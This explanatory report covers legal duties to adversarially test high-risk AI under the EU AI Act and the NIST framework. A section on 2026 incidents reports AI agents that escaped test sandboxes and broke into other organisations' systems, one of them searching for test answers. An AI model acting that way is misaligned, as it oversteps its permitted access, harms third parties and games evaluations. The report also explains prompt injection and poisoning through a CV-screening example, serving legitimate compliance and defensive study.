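# Pre-deployment adversarial testing of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

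## What are the AI Act and the NIST framework, and when do they apply?

In adversarial testing, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to make a system fail. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it before release, when weaknesses are easier to fix. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a law that requires companies to test certain AI systems before selling them or putting them to use. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI. It recommends testing, including adversarial testing.

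### The AI Act as product-safety law

The AI Act follows the pattern of European law on toys, lifts and medical devices. Before a company sells a product, it must show that the product meets a list of legal requirements (the Act calls this "conformity assessment") and mark it with the letters CE. Public authorities can later inspect the product and order it off the market. Ordinary product law mostly covers injury and damage, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

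How much a company must do under the AI Act depends on the risk. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes four classes. The Act bans practices in the first class, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the second class, only after meeting requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. The third class has transparency requirements. For instance, companies must make clear to users that a chatbot is a machine. The fourth class covers all other systems and has no obligations. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it expected about 85% of AI systems to fall into this class.

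The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies use to build their own products. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Most of the testing requirements apply to high-risk systems, so a company first needs to know whether its system is high-risk. A system can qualify in two ways.

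One is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. The list includes recruitment. The European Commission's *Employment* page uses the example of a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a score for each candidate or a list of the best five. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could lower the ranking of applicants of one sex or applicants with disabilities.

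Annex III exempts some minor tools. For example, the Commission treats a program that only checks an applicant's bar membership number against the official register as exempt, because it performs a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, can never use the exemption. A company that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before release and register the system. Borderline cases will depend on the Commission's guidelines, which it published in draft on 19 May 2026 for five weeks of consultation, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

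The other route to high-risk status is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment before sale. The European Commission gives the example of AI that times the closing of lift doors and detects obstacles between them. Even if its maker only wants to shorten waits, the AI is a safety component because the doors can injure someone if it fails.

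### Providers and deployers

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. A software firm that sells a CV-ranking tool is the provider, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with it is a deployer. If the chain commissions its own tool and runs it under its own name, it is both provider and deployer.

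The provider is responsible for testing a system before release. The full text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act covers providers outside the EU if they sell into the EU or if their system produces output for use there. An American firm that follows the NIST framework at home may well have to satisfy the Act too.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

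As of December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through Annex I.

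Lawmakers said the delay was mainly because the technical standards explaining how providers should comply were behind schedule, as were the national authorities meant to supervise providers. The Omnibus sets calendar dates for the duties to start, though an earlier idea may have been to start them whenever the standards were ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) concludes that companies should not count on a further extension, which would require another amending law.

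Other parts of the Act already apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, with enforcement of both starting in August 2026.

For systems already on sale when the new dates arrive, the European Union kept a generous exemption. The Act will reach them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. What counts is the first unit of a given type and model, so a provider that lawfully releases a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 can go on selling it to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it leaves the design alone. That is a real incentive to release early. How much it is worth is harder to say, since AI software rarely stands still for long and a significant change ends the exemption.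 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. (The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, which the Omnibus has overtaken.)

### What the Omnibus changed in the testing rules

Four articles of the Act matter most for testing. Article 9 requires risk management and testing before release. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, Article 43 covers conformity assessment procedures, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. Of these four, the Omnibus as published in the Official Journal changes only Article 43, in its third paragraph, which governs the assessment of Annex I products. One effect is that a system covered by both Annex I and Annex III follows the procedure in its product law.

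National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* concludes that the Act's core requirements are unchanged. For a CV-ranking tool that is right. For products it needs some qualification, because the European Union altered the reach of the articles while leaving their wording alone:

- The Commission must specify, by 2 August 2027, where the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 may be limited because a product law in Section A of Annex I already gives equivalent protection. The overall level of protection may not fall. Lifts and medical devices are both candidates, and nobody can yet know how much of Article 9 will remain for them.
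- Machinery moved to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly. A vision system that stops a factory robot when a worker comes near will get its AI requirements from the Machinery Regulation instead, through rules that the Commission has to write and that must apply by 2 August 2028.
- Software solely for convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes no longer counts as a safety component. The lift doors stay in, since the new text makes an exception for anything whose failure would endanger health and safety.
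- A system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The rule already stood in that other law, and the Omnibus repeats it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

### The NIST framework

NIST is a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It has no power to license AI systems or fine their makers. Its framework has no application date, and any organisation can adopt all or part of it at any time. The framework groups its recommendations under four functions.

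Govern covers the organisation itself. Under this function, a firm that makes a CV-ranking tool would decide who is responsible for the tool's risks and who can stop a release. Under Map, the firm works out the setting in which people will use the tool and whom it could harm. Measure includes most of the testing, such as finding out how often a doctored CV gets a better score than it deserves. Under Manage, the firm acts on the results by repairing the tool, accepting the remaining risk or abandoning the release. Govern applies throughout the other three functions, and NIST expects organisations to return to all four over the life of a system.

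The NIST framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate and which risks to address first. It has no "high-risk" class and no equivalent of the AI Act's Annex I or Annex III. Two firms with near-identical CV-screening tools could therefore both follow the framework and do very different amounts of testing. Under the AI Act, both tools would be high-risk and subject to the same requirements.

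### The vocabulary of attack and testing

Ordinary testing measures how well a system performs on the inputs it will normally receive. A tester might run a thousand past applications through a CV-ranking tool and compare its scores with the judgement of experienced recruiters. In adversarial testing, the tester tries to make the system fail, and might submit one weak CV in fifty disguised versions to see whether any reaches the shortlist.

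*Red teaming* is adversarial testing in which a team searches for failures without a fixed list of cases. For example, three specialists might have a week to win an interview for an unqualified candidate, with the same access as an ordinary applicant and no other instructions.

Testers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If 12 of 200 doctored CVs reach the shortlist, the rate is 6%. The risk this poses depends on how many times an attacker can try. At that rate, an attacker who applies 100 times has a more than 99% chance of reaching the shortlist at least once, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

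An *adversarial example* is an input crafted to make a model err, such as a printed jacket pattern that makes the camera in a lift door miss the wearer. *Prompt injection* targets models that read text by placing instructions in the input that divert the model from its intended use. For example, an applicant might add a line to a CV, in white text on a white page, telling the software to rank them first.

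*Poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or a ready-made component so that the model misbehaves later. For example, doctored training records could teach a CV-ranking tool to give top marks to anyone who lists a certain invented certificate. Someone testing the finished tool from outside will probably miss this unless a test CV happens to include that certificate.

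Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. The product may show or hide this text. For example, a CV-ranking model might write that the job requires five years' experience and the applicant has three, and then give a score. Attackers can target these intermediate steps too. An attack on reasoning targets the steps by which a model reaches its answer, regardless of how the attack enters the system.

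### Testing a model and testing a system

According to the Commission, an AI model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A CV-ranking tool, for example, might combine another company's general-purpose model with a PDF-to-text converter, standing instructions, a database of vacancies and a screen where recruiters see the results.

A tester can test the model by sending it text directly, but testing the system means uploading a PDF through the same form as any applicant and checking what the recruiter would see. If the model obeys hidden instructions, the attack can still fail in practice because a converter strips out white text. A model may also do well in its developer's tests but fail in the finished tool, because the converter passes on text that no recruiter will see or because its standing instructions are to trust whatever the CV contains. A good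 result for the model is useful evidence about the system, but it cannot replace testing the whole system.

The high-risk requirements apply to the system and its intended use, so one model can be part of both a high-risk recruitment tool and an unregulated recipe app. The provider of the recruitment tool is responsible for all of it, including a model that another company trained and that the provider may be unable to inspect. As amended, the Act requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the duty unless the component is a general-purpose model.

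## What testing does Article 9 require before release?

Article 9, the Act's provision on risk management and testing, does not mention attackers, red teams or adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the wording after the Omnibus, has ten short paragraphs. Whether they oblige a provider to attack its own system depends on how several phrases are read together. A legal commentary written while the Act was still a draft remains a useful guide, but it discusses testing under paragraphs 5 to 7, which are now paragraphs 6 to 8.

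### Managing risk over the life of the system

Paragraphs 1 and 2 require the provider to set up a risk management process, document it and keep it running throughout the system's life. The maker of a CV-ranking tool, for example, would first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when recruiters use the tool as intended, such as the risk that it marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. The firm would then estimate how likely and serious these risks are, and consider the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Once the tool is on sale, the firm must evaluate any further risks that appear in its monitoring data. It must also adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

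The provider chooses its own methods and timetable. The commentary suggests at least two rounds of testing, one during development and one before release, because a single round could hardly count as continuous. As a rule of thumb, it proposes that providers put more effort into foreseeing risks that could cause greater harm. It treats a risk as known if it appears in an incident database or has had wide press coverage, even if nobody at the firm has noticed it. Hidden instructions in CVs would probably count as a known risk today.

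Paragraph 3 limits the task to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. A software firm can do little about a recruiter who takes bribes from applicants, but it can make its PDF converter discard white text on a white page. Providers must still address prompt injection even though it has no complete fix, because the paragraph also covers risks that they can only mitigate. They can, however, argue about whether the cost of a measure is reasonable.

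Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how the Act's requirements affect one another. For example, a filter that rejects oddly formatted CVs would stop some attacks but might also exclude applicants whose screen-reading software produces unusual files.

Paragraph 5 requires the risk that remains after these measures (the residual risk) to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, so it cannot leave a fixable weakness in place and just warn customers about it in the manual. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it adds controls, such as a warning to the recruiter when a CV contains invisible text. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

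The provider first judges what risk is acceptable, and Article 9 sets no numerical threshold. According to the commentary, providers should weigh risks against benefits, but their own appetite for risk cannot determine what is acceptable, because the Act exists to protect other people. That seems right, but it also means that a provider could act in good faith throughout and still find that an authority disagrees with its judgement.

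### What the testing paragraphs oblige a provider to do

Testing has two purposes under paragraph 6. It helps the provider find the most suitable risk management measures, and it must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the other high-risk requirements, including those of Article 15 on robustness and cybersecurity. To choose a measure, a firm could run the same doctored CVs through two PDF converters and keep the one that lets fewer hidden instructions through. To check consistency, it could test whether the finished tool gives the same CV the same score on different days.

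Paragraph 7 allows testing in real-world conditions under Article 60 but does not require it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check conformity with the Act. Such a test does not count as a release if the provider meets the legal conditions. One condition, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, is that participants give informed consent before the test begins. Providers must also register tests of Annex III systems, and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* lists the details they must supply, starting with an EU-wide identification number for the test.

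These rules suit trial runs better than adversarial attacks. If a tester slips doctored CVs into a live recruitment round, a real applicant may lose an interview. A firm would do better to attack a copy of the tool containing past or invented applications, and to use a live trial to find out how recruiters respond to its scores.

The Omnibus added an option for products in Section B of Annex I, which now includes machinery. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, EU countries may allow real-world tests of these products if they first adopt a framework for the tests. The provider and the authority must agree on a testing plan. A maker of factory robots could then test its vision system in a working plant in a country that allows it.

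Paragraph 8 requires the provider to test at appropriate points during development and, in any event, before release. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. In practice, the provider has to decide what it will measure and what result it will accept before it sees the results. For example, if it decides that no more than 1% of doctored CVs may reach the shortlist and the tests show 4%, it cannot then raise the limit to 5%. The provider chooses the metric, the threshold and the number of test cases. If it sets an undemanding threshold at the outset, it has met the requirement to define one in advance, but it might not meet the further condition that the threshold be appropriate.

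The requirement suits fixed tests better than open-ended red teaming. With a set of 200 doctored CVs, the tester can calculate an attack success rate and compare it with a limit. If a red team finds two ways to fool the tool in a week, that result doesn't give a meaningful percentage. A firm can address this by having the red team search first, then using its findings to build a fixed test with a threshold.

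Article 9 does not specify who should run the tests, so providers need not use outside testers. According to the commentary, a provider may hire them as long as it remains responsible for the result. Paragraph 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Paragraph 10 allows a provider that already has risk management duties under other EU laws to combine the procedures.

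### Does Article 9 imply adversarial testing?

Article 9 can be read to require adversarial testing, though it doesn't use the term. A provider must evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and some of that misuse is hostile. It must also take measures against the risks it finds, and test the system to choose those measures. On this reading, the provider must therefore test how the system behaves under attack.

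Paragraph 2 explicitly requires providers to evaluate the risks of misuse, but their duty to act on that evaluation is less clear. Point (d) requires measures only against the risks identified under point (a), which concerns intended use. Read alone, it would let a provider evaluate misuse risks without addressing them. Paragraph 5 largely closes this gap by requiring the provider to reduce risks "identified and evaluated" under paragraph 2 as a whole. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, likewise reads the Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and to apply measures that reflect the state of the art.

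It is harder to say whether an outsider's attack counts as misuse. The European Commission text defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A recruiter who uses the CV tool to decide which staff to dismiss is clearly misusing it, but it is less clear whether an applicant who hides instructions in a CV is doing so. The applicant has no account and never sees a score, so a lawyer could argue that only the recruiter uses the tool, and does so exactly as intended.

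That objection does not help the provider much. If the applicant is misusing the tool, the provider must evaluate the risk as misuse. Otherwise, the harm, such as an honest applicant losing an interview to one who cheats, arises while the recruiter uses the tool for its intended purpose, and the provider must identify it as a risk of intended use if it is reasonably foreseeable. The same reasoning applies when someone who never uses the finished tool poisons its training data, which may make it discriminate against a whole group.

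Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it does not apply when a competitor copies the ranking model and harms only the provider's profits. Attacks that nobody could reasonably foresee are also outside its scope until they appear in monitoring data.

The reference to "other AI systems", which was absent from the Commission's 2021 proposal (text at Digital Policy Alert), makes it clearer that automated attacks are covered. For example, an applicant's AI assistant might rewrite a CV hundreds of times and submit each version to see which gets an interview. This can count as foreseeable misuse even if no person intended an attack.

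The argument is weakest where it moves from requiring measures to requiring tests. Paragraph 6 requires testing to identify suitable measures, but it does not require a separate test of every measure against every risk. Its performance standard and the thresholds in paragraph 8 refer to the intended purpose but not to misuse. A provider could try to address an attack through analysis instead of testing. If an engineer can confirm from the code that the converter discards all invisible text, there may be little need to test it with fifty CVs containing white text.

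For many AI systems, though, analysis will not be enough. Nobody can work out from a large language model's code how it will respond to a cleverly worded sentence in a visible part of a CV, so the provider has to try it. A tool meant to rank applicants on merit is not performing consistently for that purpose if one added sentence can change the ranking.

The argument supports a modest duty to try an attack when it is foreseeable, could harm people's health, safety or rights, and cannot be assessed reliably in any other way. A provider that has not tried such an attack will struggle to justify calling the residual risk acceptable. Article 9 does not require a red team, a minimum number of attempts or outside testers. A provider could meet this duty by testing a well-chosen list of known attacks, without an open-ended search. No authority has enforced this reading, because the high-risk requirements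 do not yet apply.

### How much of the detail is left to providers

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, measured how far the Act's high-risk requirements address risks specific to AI. They split the text into 111 single statements and removed those that imposed no duty of their own, only gave permission, or concerned someone other than providers and deployers. This left 87 requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted these into three classes, with each vote weighted by the rater's confidence.

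| Class of requirement | Number | Share of the 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly about an AI-specific risk | 27 | 31% |
| Running a process | 40 | 46% |
| Producing documents | 20 | 23% |

All 18 requirements in Article 9 are in the process class. The AI-specific requirements are mostly in Article 10 on data (11), Article 14 on human oversight (8) and Article 15 (6). The researchers also listed 40 risk sources that the requirements address. The list includes data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial inputs, all from Article 15.

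Schnitzer and colleagues argue that Article 9 is still relevant to attacks. They treat it as an overarching requirement under which providers must find the risks for themselves, and they describe their 40 sources as a minimum, so a provider that works through only that list has not finished the job. The study also shows that the article gives providers little help with the search, because none of the 18 requirements names an attack.

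The figure of 27 also deserves some caution. The raters agreed least on this class, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), the lowest value the researchers accepted as substantial. One pair of raters reached only 0.46 on a similar measure. All four raters work at the same institution, and the researchers acknowledge that people with similar training can agree and still be wrong. They would like lawyers to repeat the exercise. The researchers used the Act as originally published, before the Omnibus, but the wording of Article 9 has not changed since.

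### The exclusion for testing before release

Article 2(8) at first seems to contradict the requirement to test before release. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on AI systems or models before their release. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exclusion remains after the Omnibus.

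The duty to test depends on release. A firm that builds a CV-ranking tool, tests it carelessly and abandons it has not breached Article 9. If the firm sells the tool, it must be able to show that it tested properly beforehand, and the research exclusion no longer protects it if it did not. According to Recital 25, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, the exclusion exists because the Act should support innovation and should not undermine research and development (text as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu).

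The exclusion does not override other EU law during development, so a firm testing with real CVs must still comply with data protection law. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a provider needs consent and registration for a live trial but not for an attack on a copy in its own laboratory. When it proposed the Omnibus, the European Commission acknowledged that companies wanted guidance on how the exclusion works in practice, and said it would give priority to guidance for fields such as medical devices.

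### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke out of their developers' test environments. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes the best-known case. On 9 July, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, an agent escaped through an unknown flaw in software between the test environment and the internet. It then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

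Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or pages with no login. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

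These were general-purpose models, and the Commission can already enforce the rules for them. But Article 2(8) covers systems and models in the same sentence, so an interpretation adopted for OpenAI could later affect the maker of a recruitment tool whose test agent emails real employers.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The argument against coverage is that the companies were testing, and the Act excludes testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something enters the market. It is therefore poorly suited to a model that has harmed someone without ever being on sale.

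The Commission takes a wider view, though its statements are not fully consistent. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models have duties from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required on a May incident in which models under test escaped and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

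The official's position is hard to find in the text, because Article 2(8) has no exception for tests that affect the EU market. The closest is the exception for testing in real-world conditions. A model with a live internet connection is in real surroundings, whatever its developer believes. But the European Commission defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, to check its conformity, and a break-in at another company does not much resemble that.

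The first of two other routes is to treat a company's internal use of a model as enough to bring it under the Act. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models never released to the public may still be covered, and notes that OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. This route would help less with a model that only ever ran in tests. Also, the Act's definition of putting a system into service for one's own use refers to use in the Union, and both companies are American.

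The other approach is to look at the company's conduct instead of the escaped model's status. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach looks stronger if the company already has a related model on the EU market, because the duty to assess that model's risks does not depend on when the test took place. The Commission would still have to show that the failure concerned the released model.

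The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

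## Does the AI Act require adversarial testing of high-risk systems?

Under Article 9, a provider's tests must ensure that the system meets the other high-risk requirements. One of these, Article 15, requires high-risk systems to withstand attackers but does not mention testing. The Act uses the term "adversarial testing" only for the most capable general-purpose models, and lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from that.

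### Errors and attacks

Paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Paragraph 4 covers robustness, and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity.

In the Act, "robustness" mostly means coping with accidents, although engineers often use the word to include resistance to attack. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. For example, a CV-ranking tool should cope with a badly scanned CV, and a lift-door camera with a dirty lens. Backup and fail-safe plans can help. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 75 Resilience of high-risk AI systems* mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens, so a lift might hold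 its doors open when the camera's view is obscured.

Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later training data, or reduce them as far as possible. For example, a CV-ranking tool might retrain itself on the applicants whom recruiters hire. Because recruiters mostly look at the people it ranked highly, an early bias against applicants with career breaks would reappear in the new training data as apparent evidence against them.

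Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, so a tool meant to rank applicants on merit must keep doing so when some of them try to interfere. Recital 76 adds that attackers may target the training data, the trained model or the ordinary IT around it, so the threats include stolen administrator passwords as well as doctored CVs.

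It isn't entirely clear who counts as an unauthorised third party. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV very probably does, because applicants may upload CVs but have no permission to change the ranking. A recruiter who prompts the tool to rank people by age is a harder case, because the recruiter is an authorised user. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 as covering both users and third parties who deliberately try to get round a system's safeguards. That interpretation is broader than the Article's wording, but the difference may not matter much, because Article 9 already requires the provider to consider the recruiter's behaviour as foreseeable misuse.

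The same strange CV could fall under either paragraph, depending on whether the applicant meant harm. But testing for accidents does not replace testing against attacks. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial changes to an input as non-random and designed to make an error as likely as possible. A tool that handles a thousand random typos may still fail on a sentence that an attacker spent a day finding.

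### The attacks that Article 15 names

Paragraph 5 lists five items that a provider's technical measures should address where appropriate:

| Item in the list | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering with training data | Someone plants records that teach a CV-ranking tool to favour an invented certificate |
| Model poisoning | Tampering with a pre-trained component used in training | Someone publishes a free language model with a hidden trigger, and the provider builds on it |
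| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Crafting an input that makes the model err | A patterned jacket hides its wearer from a lift-door camera |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting information that should stay private | An applicant questions a recruitment chatbot until it reveals details of other applicants |
| Model flaws | The Act gives no definition | Possibly any weakness in the model that an attacker could use |

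The list does not mention prompt injection. Most of it dates from the Commission's 2021 proposal, before products based on large language models were common. Prompt injection fits fairly well under adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. Obeying hidden text can be considered a mistake because the tool's purpose is to rank applicants, though a provider might object that the model's developer trained it to follow instructions. The general duty at the start of paragraph 5 applies whether or not an attack is on the list. It is less clear how far the paragraph covers attacks on a model's reasoning.

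It is also unclear whether Article 15 covers copying a model. *Regulating AI Agents* reads the article as covering interference with a system's behaviour, not theft of the underlying model. The opening sentence of paragraph 5 supports this reading, since copying a model does not alter its outputs. But the paragraph also lists confidentiality attacks, and the law firm Lewis Silkin explains that some of these extract enough information to rebuild a model with similar performance. A provider would be unwise to ignore such attacks.

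### What "where appropriate" changes

The words "where appropriate" apply to the measures against each item on the list, so a provider can leave out measures against an attack that poses no real threat to its system. For example, a lift company that films all its own training footage and trains its model from scratch faces little risk of outsiders poisoning its data. A company that starts with a free model from the internet faces a much higher risk of model poisoning.

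The same words do not qualify the general duty at the start of the paragraph, so the system must be resilient in any case. Taken literally, this is stricter than the rule for accidents, which only requires systems to be as resilient "as possible". No provider could meet an absolute standard. Lewis Silkin, drawing on a 2024 NIST report about attacks on AI, notes that developers have no foolproof defence. The sensible view is that the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1 also applies to attacks. Article 15 does not specify that level, and Lewis Silkin criticises the Act for explaining little about the attacks or what might be appropriate.

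A provider that leaves out a measure also needs a reason that an authority would accept, and evidence for any factual claim behind that reason.

### The explicit duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* shows. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

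The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 114* states that models should be evaluated, particularly before their first release, and that internal staff or independent outsiders may do the testing. CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* quotes Annex XI, which requires the documentation to include, where applicable, a detailed description of the measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)".

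This duty gives only limited help to someone building a high-risk system. The developer of a large model must look for systemic risks, such as whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, but does not have to check whether hidden white text in a CV changes an applicant's ranking. Many high-risk systems, including most cameras in lift doors, don't contain such a model.

### What the Code of Practice adds

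The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet Article 55. Signing the code is voluntary. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), describes such codes as having limited legal effect. They give no presumption of conformity, the legal advantage that comes with meeting an official European standard.

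Companies that sign the chapter agree to evaluate their models for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state-of-the-art. The evaluations must include some open-ended testing, and the chapter lists red teaming among the suitable methods. Companies must also attack their own safeguards, for example with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) or by retraining the model to remove its refusals. Evaluators should put about as much effort into drawing out the model's capabilities as they would realistically expect from people trying to misuse it.

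Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless their model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and could find nobody qualified.

Article 15 contains no comparable requirement for providers of high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. The developer of a very capable model could therefore already be fined for skipping adversarial testing, whereas Article 15 does not yet apply to the maker of a CV-ranking tool.

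### The case against a duty

EU courts interpret laws by their wording, context and purpose. The wording gives a provider of a high-risk system a good argument that it need not do adversarial testing. Lawmakers used the term "adversarial testing" in Article 55, Annex XI and Recital 114, but left it out of the high-risk requirements.

Other provisions follow the same pattern. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but does not mention cybersecurity. Annex IV, which covers the technical documentation for high-risk systems, requires signed test reports and metrics for accuracy and robustness, and separately requires a description of the cybersecurity measures. The omission could also be a deliberate concession to small companies, since a ten-person firm selling recruitment software cannot test on the scale of OpenAI.

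The 2026 amendments slightly strengthen the argument. Lawmakers left Article 15 unchanged even though they had red teaming in mind. A recital of the Omnibus accepts red teaming as a legitimate way to check whether an AI system complies with the new ban on generating child sexual abuse material.

This contrast is weaker evidence of intent than a difference within a single draft would be, because the two passages were written at different stages. The Commission proposed a duty to resist unauthorised third parties in 2021, in a draft that had no chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators added that chapter later. Still, they also added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks to the list of attacks in Article 15, and they could have added a testing duty at the same time.

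### The case for a duty

The best legal argument that the Act requires adversarial testing combines three articles. Article 9 requires tests that ensure compliance with the other high-risk requirements, and Article 15 makes resilience to attack one of those requirements. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested and validated the system. A provider cannot truthfully state that level without having tested the system's cybersecurity.

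Scanning servers for known security holes and checking who has access to the training data are useful cybersecurity tests, but they cannot show whether adding one sentence to a CV moves an applicant up the list. A lawyer could still argue that cybersecurity testing need not involve attacking the AI. *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation by Laura Jugel of the Commission's AI Office (Jugel, 2025), says that cybersecurity under the Act goes beyond the security of IT infrastructure and that high-risk systems must be resilient against adversarial attacks. The slides do not specify a test.

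The alternative to testing a system with attacks is to prove that they cannot succeed. Tamponi and colleagues describe formal methods that prove robustness mathematically, but only under restrictive assumptions. An engineer might prove that small changes in brightness never alter a small image classifier's output, but nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model that reads CVs.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) also lists resistance to manipulation as something to verify under Article 15. Its methods for testing resilience include stress testing with extreme loads and unusual cases, and "chaos engineering", in which testers deliberately cause faults in a realistic environment. These methods go further than a written description of the safeguards, but deliberately causing faults is different from testing against an attacker who changes tactics after each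 failure.

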